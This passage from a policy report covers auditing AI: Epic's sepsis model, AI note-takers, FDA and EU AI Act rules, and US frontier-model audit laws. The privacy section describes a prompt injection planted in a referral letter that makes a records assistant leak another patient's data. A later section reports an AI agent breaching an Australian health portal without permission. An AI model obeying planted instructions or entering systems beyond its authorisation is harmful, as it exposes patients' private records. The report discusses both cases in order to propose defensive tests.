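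Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and ask for them again after every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital with only one realistic supplier may have to accept whatever that supplier offers.

The discrimination rule is a poor substitute for the cards. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in the tools they use, but it doesn't address a tool that misses two-thirds of cases in every group, because that tool treats the groups equally.

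### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common among hospital patients. Epic Systems, the largest American vendor of hospital records, built a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from data already in the record. Epic developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

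In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. With the alarm threshold set within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alarms in 6,971 stays (18%). An alarm was most likely to help patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics, and the model flagged only 183 of them.

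Epic reported in its own documents that its sepsis model had a 0.76 to 0.83 probability of ranking a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Wong and colleagues found a probability of 0.63; chance would give 0.5.

Timing may explain much of the gap. When Wong and colleagues also counted predictions made up to three hours after sepsis had begun, the score rose to 0.80. By then doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, and those orders appear in the record the model uses.

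Another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, investigated this in 2024 using about 77,000 hospital stays. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model's predictions apparently reflected doctors' existing suspicions more than they anticipated them. An auditor who accepted the vendor's choice of time window would have confirmed the vendor's figure and missed this problem.

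Epic objected that Wong and colleagues had not tuned the model to their hospital, as a customer should before using it. In 2022 it released a new version, which the news site STAT reported used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. STAT also reported that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training probably makes the model better for each hospital, but it also means that each hospital has a different model.

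Some evidence on the old version was favourable. In a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues sent the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the alert group typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. A weak model can evidently be useful when staff respond well to its alerts, and a behaviour test of the model alone would not have shown this. Both the Cleveland trial and Kamran's study used data from before the 2022 rewrite, so neither is evidence about the version Epic sells now.

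### Why one alert in eight was right

In Wong and colleagues' study, the model's *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases it flagged, was 33%. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis it did not flag, was 83%. The *prevalence* of sepsis, the share of all patients who developed it, was 7%.

Take 1,000 patients. Seventy develop sepsis, and the model flags 33% of them, or about 23. The other 930 do not, but the model flags 17% of them anyway, or about 158. That makes 181 alerts, of which 23 are right, so about one alert in eight is correct. In general, if *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is prevalence, the share of alerts that are correct is

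*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

Statisticians call this the *positive predictive value*. It depends on the hospital's patients as well as on the model.

| Patients who develop sepsis | Correct alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 patients | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 167 | About 1 in 26 |
| 7% | 23 | 158 | About 1 in 8 |
| 15% | 50 | 145 | About 1 in 4 |

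Nurses at the first hospital would investigate 26 patients to find one with sepsis. If a national auditor certified the tool because one alert in four was correct at a hospital like the last one, the certificate would greatly overstate how often alerts are correct at the first hospital.

The first hospital cannot fix this by only putting its own prevalence into the formula, because sensitivity and specificity change too. Daniel Ostermayer and colleagues tested Epic's model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Their results imply that about 2.6% of visits involved sepsis. At that prevalence, with Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, the formula predicts that about one alert in 20 would be correct. In fact, about one in 13 was correct, but the model caught only 15% of the sepsis cases. Patrick Lyons and colleagues found that even among nine hospitals in one network, the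 model's ranking score varied widely, from 0.55, barely above chance, to 0.73.

National auditors could still reject a tool that fails everywhere. They could also identify a misleading choice of time window once, so that hospitals would not each have to discover it. Each hospital would then have to check how the tool performs on its own wards.

To check locally whether the tool's sensitivity is about 33%, to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs about 340 sepsis cases. That means about 4,900 stays at 7% prevalence and 17,000 at 2%, which could take a small hospital several years. Similar small hospitals could pool their results, but the average might hide one hospital where the tool works badly.

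Hospitals can also learn from how often staff overrule a tool. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Some of those may have been hard cases that the AI was right to refer to clinicians, so the 58% is not an error rate, but the requests that clinicians approved are the ones an auditor should read first.

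### Which tools the FDA reviews

ONC's argument for removing the model cards relies partly on the FDA, which regulates medical devices, including some software. Congress limited the FDA's powers over software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Ordinary record-keeping software is generally not a device. Software that advises a health professional is generally not a device either, provided it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the professional can review the reasons for its advice without relying mainly on the software.

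In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of these limits. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

| Tool in or connected to the record | Does the FDA review it? |
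|---|---|
| Appointment and billing software | No |
| Suggestion of a drug, with the reasons and sources shown | Generally not |
| Note-taker that only drafts a record of the visit | Generally not |
| Urgent alarm for sepsis or stroke | Yes, in principle |
| Software that finds tumours in scans | Yes |

The sepsis entry includes the words "in principle" because Epic sold its original model without FDA authorisation. The agency first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis in April 2024, and that tool came from another company, Prenosis.

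FDA review has more force than ONC's certificate, because a company generally cannot sell a device without the required authorisation. Government reviewers make the decision, whereas in Europe private bodies assess most higher-risk devices. But the reviewers mostly examine studies the manufacturer ran or commissioned, and authorisation does not show that the tool will work at a particular hospital.

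The FDA handles updates better than most regulators do. Since December 2022 the law has explicitly let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they might create. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

A plan for the ward tool might allow the vendor to retrain the model once a year on new records. Before each release, the vendor would test the new version on 5,000 unseen patient stays from five hospitals, and could ship it only if sensitivity stayed above 80% and specificity above 90%. Adding a new use, such as predicting sepsis in children, would fall outside the plan and probably need a new application. The plan settles in advance which updates need a fresh review, but the vendor still runs the tests. A compulsory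 audit could use the same kind of plan and have an outsider check a sample of the updates.

### AI note-takers

Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. These *ambient scribes* mostly avoid FDA review because they record what happened and don't recommend treatment.

In a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, clinicians checked every sentence of 450 notes that AI had written from consultation transcripts. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.5%) contained something the transcript did not support. The clinicians judged 84 of these errors, almost one for every five notes, serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care if nobody corrected them. These figures include notes written with early versions of the system's instructions. By improving the instructions, the researchers reduced serious errors below published rates for human note-takers.

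Omissions were more common. The notes left out 1,712 relevant statements, 286 of them serious. Omissions are also harder for a doctor to catch than invented details, because nothing in the draft shows that an allergy, for example, is missing.

In a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, also published in 2025, 238 doctors used one of two AI note-takers or neither. One tool cut the time its users spent on each note by nearly 10%. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies and one mild safety incident. These reports probably understate the errors, because doctors could only report the ones they noticed.

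An auditor should therefore compare notes with recordings. But hospitals and vendors often delete recordings quickly to protect patients' privacy, which destroys the evidence. A hospital could ask a random sample of patients for permission to keep their recordings for a few weeks. If an auditor found no serious errors in 300 notes, they could conclude by the rule of three that fewer than about 1% of notes contain one. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that could still mean a serious error every week.

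### Voluntary schemes

With few federal requirements for these tools, private organisations have written their own. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published joint guidance. They asked hospitals to set up AI governance, protect patient data, monitor how tools perform, assess bias, train staff, tell patients about AI where appropriate, and report safety incidents confidentially. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certificate. The coalition also publishes a template for model cards, which hospitals could require in contracts to replace the cards that HTI-5 removes.

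The guidance is a process standard, so a hospital could follow it and still use a tool as weak as the original sepsis model. The hospital would at least have to check the tool's results, and regular monitoring might well have revealed that model's weakness before 2021. The Joint Commission could make the guidance nearly compulsory by adding AI checks to its accreditation standards. Few accredited hospitals could ignore them, because Medicare accepts the commission's accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets federal health and safety conditions.

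### Privacy needs a separate check

An audit has to test accuracy and privacy separately, because a good result on one is no evidence about the other. A sepsis model that runs entirely on a hospital's own computers can protect every record and still miss two-thirds of cases, while a very accurate note-taking tool can send recordings to a company that has no right to keep them.

The main federal health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors. Its Security Rule requires them to analyse risks to electronic records, limit who can open them, log activity and evaluate their safeguards periodically. They can do the evaluation themselves. The health department also runs audits, but its inspector general reported in 2024 that those audits had covered only 8 of 180 HIPAA requirements.

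In January 2025 the department proposed stricter rules, including encryption and a compliance audit at least once a year. It has since taken the final rule off its current agenda and delayed it until at least July 2027, according to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026). The association objects that the proposal would require organisations to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. This flexible wording can keep up with technology, but an auditor needs to know which standard to apply. The department could solve this by publishing a list of accepted standards and updating it every year.

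HIPAA applies to hospitals and their contractors, but it generally stops protecting a record once a patient sends it to an independent consumer app. This gap will matter more as records become easier to move. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a new federal rule will let patients get their records faster.

Ordinary security checks can also miss problems peculiar to AI. Suppose a hospital lets an AI assistant read all its records to summarise any patient's history. Someone sends the hospital a referral letter with a hidden instruction to include another patient's test results in the summary. If the assistant follows the instruction, the access log shows a program opening records it had permission to open. An AI audit could look for this and related faults.

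| What the auditor asks | How the auditor could test it |
|---|---|
| Can hidden text make the assistant disclose records? | Plant instructions in fake letters and emails |
| Does the assistant mix up patients? | Create fake patients with unusual details and search for those details in other patients' notes |
| Does the model repeat records from its training data? | Prompt it with the start of a training record and see whether it completes the rest |
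| Does the vendor keep or reuse patient data? | Compare the contract with the vendor's storage and training logs |

The first two tests need only the assistant and fake records, so even a small hospital could afford them. The third needs some of the real training records, and the last, a company check, requires access to the vendor's systems.

Auditors create a privacy risk when they handle real records. The hospital can reduce this risk by running the auditor's tests on its own computers and releasing only the totals. If records must leave the hospital, it can remove names and replace dates with hours since admission, which would still let an auditor tell whether a sepsis alarm came before or after the doctor's first test.

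### The agent outside the record system

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to a November report in the Australian magazine *Information Age*.

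An audit limited to the AI models inside Medicare's systems would have missed this risk because the agent came from outside, and so would model cards for every tool in the portal. Operators of health databases therefore need to test their defences against AI agents, including those whose owners never meant to attack. The test could give an agent an ordinary task, such as collecting health statistics, and check whether it bypasses a login page when the public data run out.

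The agent's developer is responsible for the other half of the job, whether or not it sells to hospitals. An auditor would check what limits the company puts on its agents' internet access, whether its monitoring detects when an agent enters a system without permission, and who has to warn the system's owner. The three-month gap in Australia suggests a simple drill. The auditor sets up a fake patient portal, has one of the company's agents break into it during a test, and measures how long the company takes to notice and to call the number on the portal's contact page.

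## The European Union's AI Act: one law, three different answers

American election offices, army commands and hospitals buy AI under separate rules. The European Union has a single law for most uses of AI, but it also treats the three settings differently. A company that sells AI for persuading voters assesses its own product, while one that sells AI for diagnosing patients usually has to hire an outside assessor. A company that sells AI only to the armed forces has no duties under the law.

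The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sorts AI mainly by its intended purpose. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and requires disclosure for others, such as chatbots and deepfakes. *High-risk* systems are legal, but the provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) must first show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act imposes few or no duties on most other AI systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

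A system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. Its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including biometrics, policing and democratic processes. Or it may be part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under another EU law.

### Three settings, three classifications

A tool sold to political parties that predicts which voters are undecided and writes each of them a personal message would be high-risk, because Annex III covers AI intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum or the voting behaviour" of individuals. The European Commission's *Recital 62* page attributes this classification to the risks of outside interference with the right to vote and harm to democracy and the rule of law.

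The company would find it hard to avoid this classification. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the classification would apply even if a person approved every message, because the tool's purpose would stay the same. Splitting the tool into a predictor and a writer would not help either, because the guidelines treat parts that work together as one system. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, according to the copy of the classification rule published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

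Annex III leaves out AI whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software for planning canvassers' routes. A harder case is a tool that ranks voters by how persuadable they are and gives the ranking to campaign staff, who write the letters themselves. Voters never see the ranking, so the company could argue that Annex III doesn't cover its tool. The rule about profiling wouldn't bring the tool in, because it applies only to systems that Annex III already covers. A tool could therefore profile millions of voters without being classified as high-risk. Separate EU rules on political advertising require explicit consent before a campaign uses people's data to target them online, but they don't require anyone to check the tool before sale.

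The classification also depends on what the provider intends. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* calls the high-risk rules particularly relevant to democratic processes because they affect election integrity. But a general chatbot that changes people's votes falls outside these rules if its provider never intended that use.

The Act also seems not to cover the tools that caused the most trouble in American election offices. Signature checkers are not meant to influence anyone's vote, and the Act leaves out biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. Software that follows rules written entirely by people does not count as AI under the Act, so the Texas voter lists and India's checks for "logical discrepancies" would probably fall outside it altogether. American certification covers vote-counting machines and the EU Act covers some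 AI meant to influence votes, but neither covers the software used to decide whose ballot counts.

Health AI can be high-risk for either reason. Software that looks for lung cancer in chest X-rays is a medical device. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that AI in such products is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device law requires that assessment for nearly all software that informs a diagnosis. Annex III adds some health uses that do not necessarily involve a medical device, such as deciding who is eligible for public health care, pricing health insurance and prioritising emergency calls. A system that is both a medical device and listed in Annex III follows the device procedure.

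The Act doesn't cover AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), whether a soldier or a contractor operates it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* gives two reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to member states, and public international law is a more suitable framework for defence. International law limits what an army may attack, but it doesn't require an independent assessor to test the army's software. EU countries could write such a requirement themselves.

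The word "exclusively" matters to companies with more than one kind of customer. If a firm sells an image-analysis tool to both an army and the border police, the version for the police has to comply. The boundary between national security and ordinary public security is less clear, which will create legal uncertainty, according to a post on the legal forum Verfassungsblog. For example, an intelligence agency and a police force might use the same software to watch the same suspect, but the Act would apply only to the police.

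| Example | High-risk? | Who checks before sale? | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that writes messages to undecided voters | Yes | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Planner for canvassers' routes | No | Nobody | – |
| Signature checker for postal ballots | Probably not | Nobody | – |
| Software that finds tumours in X-rays | Yes | A notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Health-insurance pricing model | Yes | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
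| Targeting software sold only to armies | Outside the Act | Nobody under the Act | – |

### What a provider has to show

The voter tool and the X-ray tool must meet the same general requirements. The details below are invented, but they show the kind of evidence each company would need.

| Requirement | Voter tool | X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A list of possible harms, such as messages that discourage voting, with a remedy for each | A list that includes overlooked tumours and needless follow-up scans |
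| Data quality | Evidence that the polling data represent rural and older voters | X-rays from a suitable range of patients and machines |
| Technical documentation | How the company designed, trained and tested the tool | The same, combined with the medical-device file |
| Logs | Which version wrote which message | Which version read which image |
| Instructions for users | The tool's known errors and the uses to avoid | The patients and machines it suits |
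| Human oversight | Staff can stop a batch of messages | A radiologist can overrule the tool |
| Accuracy and robustness | How often it predicts voters' opinions correctly | How many tumours it misses, including on blurred images |
| Security | Defences against planted text that alters the messages | Defences against altered images |

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Providers must define their measures and thresholds before they test, but they decide where to set the thresholds and, within reason, how much testing is enough.

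Suppose the X-ray company decides that its tool may miss at most 10% of tumours, and tests it on 200 X-rays that each show a tumour. The tool misses 20 and passes. With so few cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 15%. If it missed 200 out of 2,000, the range would narrow to roughly 9% to 11%. A company assessing itself has little reason to run the larger test, but an outside assessor could demand it.

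Accuracy is a poor safeguard for the voter tool. If the tool gets better at predicting who is undecided and what will move them, it also gets better at changing votes, which is the reason it is on the list. The requirements come from product safety, where a more accurate product is usually safer. An assessor would learn more by checking a sample of the tool's messages for false claims about polling dates than by measuring its accuracy.

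### How the two tools reach the market

The voter tool's provider follows a procedure called *internal control*, which is a first-party audit in the terms used earlier. The company sets up a quality management system (written procedures for design, testing and correcting faults), compiles the technical documentation and checks both against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on European toys and kettles, and enters the tool in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body", so no outsider examines the tool before a campaign uses it.

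Regulators can investigate later. They can demand the documentation, order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But an election may be over before an investigation ends.

The X-ray company has to apply to a *notified body*, a private assessor that a national government has approved. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the assessor's main tasks are to examine the company's quality management system and its technical documentation. For AI, the assessor can also see the training and test data. If the company's tests are inadequate, the assessor can require more tests or run its own. It can ask for the trained model, including its internal numbers, once other reasonable methods have failed.

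These powers give auditors better access than most American rules do, and several go beyond level 1 of the four assurance levels described earlier. The weakness, as with American voting-machine laboratories, is that the company chooses and pays the notified body. One notified body had certified the French maker of faulty breast implants.

A *substantial modification* of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly accepts plans for future changes.

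Among the systems listed in Annex III, only some biometric systems require outside assessment, and even their providers can assess themselves if they fully follow official standards. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, including elections, without a new Act of Parliament. Before doing so, it has to consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies are available.

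### Standards that are still missing

The Act's requirements are broad, so the EU relies on *harmonised standards* to turn them into instructions engineers can follow. A provider that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider can use another method, but then has to show that it is good enough.

In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, came out in October 2025. In July 2026 EU lawmakers were still citing late standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

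Companies can prepare with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for *AI management systems*, which are the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI. Private firms can audit and certify a company against the standard, but the certificate does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard. Because ISO/IEC 42001 covers processes and lets an organisation largely set its own objectives, a certificate would not show how many tumours the X-ray tool misses.

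The voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is looser still, because it offers no certificate and deliberately leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Neither document sets a performance threshold. Medical device assessors are better placed because they use established standards for quality and risk management, and device law requires clinical evidence that a product's benefits outweigh its risks. A notified body could reject the X-ray tool for missing far more tumours than competing tools.

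Harmonised standards could set numerical limits, but a general standard for every high-risk system probably won't, because a tolerable error rate for finding tumours is unrelated to a tolerable rate for ranking job applicants. The limits would have to come from standards for particular products, written by specialists in the field.

A provider of biometric systems can avoid outside assessment by a notified body only by following a harmonised standard or an official substitute. The standards are late, so outside assessment is compulsory until a standard or substitute exists, and will then become optional.

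### The digital omnibus

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying them, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026, days before the deadline.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as the voter tool | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
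| AI in regulated products, such as the X-ray tool | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The official reasons for the delay were that standards and guidance were late, that national authorities were not ready, and that companies would face higher costs than lawmakers had expected. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

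Critics disputed these arguments. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities raised concerns about how a delay would affect people's rights while AI was developing so quickly. Civil-society groups called the wider package of digital changes a rollback of fundamental rights. The Act's requirements have been public since 2024, and a company can keep logs or test for errors without waiting for a European standard.

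The case for delay seems stronger for the X-ray tool, because it needs an assessor who may not yet be available and medical device law already covers it. A shortage of assessors doesn't justify delay for the voter tool, since its provider doesn't need one. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have covered AI tools first sold for the campaign in France's spring 2027 presidential election.

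The treatment of older systems may matter more than the dates. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its voter tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then describe every update as minor. Regulators will have to decide whether retraining on a new country's voters counts as a significant change. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but this deadline does not cover tools meant for political parties, which are not public authorities.

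Regulated products caused the most trouble in the negotiations. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article on a legal news site, reported that disagreement over them had delayed a deal expected in April 2026. Lawmakers eventually moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, with equivalent requirements to follow under machinery law, but kept medical devices in it. For medical devices, the European Union made explicit that the procedure includes assessing the provider's quality management system and regularly checking it afterwards.

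The omnibus also stopped companies from choosing their own assessors, though only in a few cases. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and that system needs outside assessment, the Commission is now responsible for the assessment. The provider still pays, but the Commission delegates the work to a notified body that acts on its behalf and can be removed immediately if it performs badly. Medical devices are excluded and the voter tool needs no outside assessment, so for now the arrangement mainly covers biometric systems.

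### Costs and a shortage of assessors

The Commission estimated the costs in 2021, before lawmakers had settled the final text. For a typical high-risk system priced at €170,000, it expected meeting the requirements to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the price.

A supporting study led by the Brussels think tank CEPS found a much larger cost for companies without a quality management system. Setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had opposed compulsory audits in the United States, used such figures to warn that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for a single high-risk system. CEPS researchers replied that many companies already had a quality system and would not have to pay for a new one.

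Both sides can be right about different companies. A device maker already needs a quality system, so the X-ray company would only have to extend it. A start-up whose only product is the voter tool might have to build one from nothing. If a larger firm spread a €330,000 system over 20 products, it would pay €16,500 for each. The rules therefore favour large firms. The omnibus is meant to offset this by letting more small companies use simplified procedures and paperwork.

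More funding cannot immediately increase the number of assessors. By 2025 about 50 notified bodies could assess medical devices under the current EU device law, and certification often took more than a year. The EU had already extended the deadlines for older devices in 2023, partly because there were too few assessors. Assessing AI also requires expertise in machine learning, which not every body that can assess heart monitors will have.

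The omnibus lets existing device assessors check the AI requirements under certain conditions, but they must apply for formal approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that applied on the last day would have just over six months before the device rules begin. Applicants must also specify which kinds of AI they can assess, using separate codes for images, text, generative AI and agents, among others. There could therefore be many approved bodies but very few that can assess an AI agent that orders tests for patients.

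### Outside evaluation of general-purpose models

The Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in recent American laws. The Commission's AI Office can also apply these duties to smaller models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites estimates from May 2026 that about 18 models exceeded the EU threshold. Developers of models subject to these duties must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act lets developers do the evaluations themselves.

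A voluntary *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies that sign it agree to have independent experts evaluate their most capable models as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show the AI Office that they comply with the Act in some other way.

A developer that has signed the Code can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as a similar model that has already been through the process, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 working days.

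In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued while the Code was still in draft that only the second exception should exist, and only after a four-week search. They pointed out that the EU already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. They also argued that compulsory evaluation would help small companies that build on a large developer's model, as well as the public, because these companies have too little bargaining power to demand evidence that the model is safe. According to CSIS, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting, said companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry objected that outside evaluation went beyond the Act.

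The exception for similar models saves developers from paying for the same tests after every small update. But the developer makes the first judgement that two models are similar, and the blind tests described earlier show how much a little extra training can change a model's behaviour. A stricter version would require an outsider to confirm the similarity with a short set of tests before the developer could use the exception. The exception for developers who search for an evaluator and fail to find one should matter less as more evaluators enter the market, unless developers offer terms that no good evaluator would accept.

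The Code also covers large-scale manipulation, so an outside evaluator might test whether a general chatbot can shift people's political opinions even though its maker never intended it for elections. The high-risk list misses that danger. If a campaign turned the chatbot into a voter-targeting tool, the campaign could become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the omnibus, the chatbot's developer would have to share its technical documentation and known faults with the campaign, unless the developer had clearly ruled out any high-risk use. Many developers will probably rule out such use in their terms, and a campaign that ignored those terms would have to assess its tool without the developer's help.

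## Illinois and the FRONTIER Act: compulsory audits of AI developers

The European Union lets developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate those models themselves. From 2028, Illinois will require some of the same developers to hire an outside auditor. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would do this nationally and add a second, more demanding audit for the biggest companies. Both measures address disasters on the scale of a biological attack, so they leave out most of what can go wrong in an election office, an army command or a hospital.

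### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law covers *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

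From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its own written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must also hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the framework and with related rules on publication and truthful statements, explains any material deviation, and assesses the company's internal controls. This is a company check, in the terms used earlier, and an auditor could complete it without running a model.

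The law sets no date for finishing an audit, so the first report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. It also doesn't require an audit before release, so a developer could launch a new model the week after the auditor leaves, and no auditor would have to examine that launch until the following year.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with specialists in frontier-model safety. The developer can choose any auditor who meets these conditions, because Illinois does not license AI auditors. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but mostly don't yet exist for AI.

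Auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets but weaken the audit somewhat, because someone comparing a long safety policy with thousands of test records will miss things without notes.

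Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected the state to obtain some.

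The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. A published finding that the company broke its promises is probably a bigger deterrent.

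Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but the auditor checks compliance with a different section of the law. An auditor could therefore find full compliance at a company that had reported an incident three months late, unless the company had also promised prompt reporting in its framework.

### Publication without an audit in California and New York

The law firm Cooley notes that neither California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires an independent audit of compliance. Both resemble the Illinois law in most other ways, requiring large developers to publish a framework, describe each new model and report serious incidents.

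SB 53 doesn't set a standard for the framework's content either. Developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required risk assessments and safeguards, subject to third-party auditing, before a developer released a model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

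The table compares the three state laws with the two audit tiers of the FRONTIER Act. All use a threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Law or bill | Large developers, by revenue and spending | Compulsory outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Revenue over $500 million a year | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Revenue over $500 million a year | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
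| Illinois SB 315 | Revenue over $500 million a year | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly compliance audit | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus a licensed assessor's judgment at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |

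### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's rules for frontier models closely followed the three state laws.

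The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is a bill that would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system. It would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit, in wording almost identical to the Illinois requirement. Very large developers would also have to retain an *independent verification organization* (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the under secretary. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and risk reduction are good enough. Its assessment would also cover unreleased models the company uses internally.

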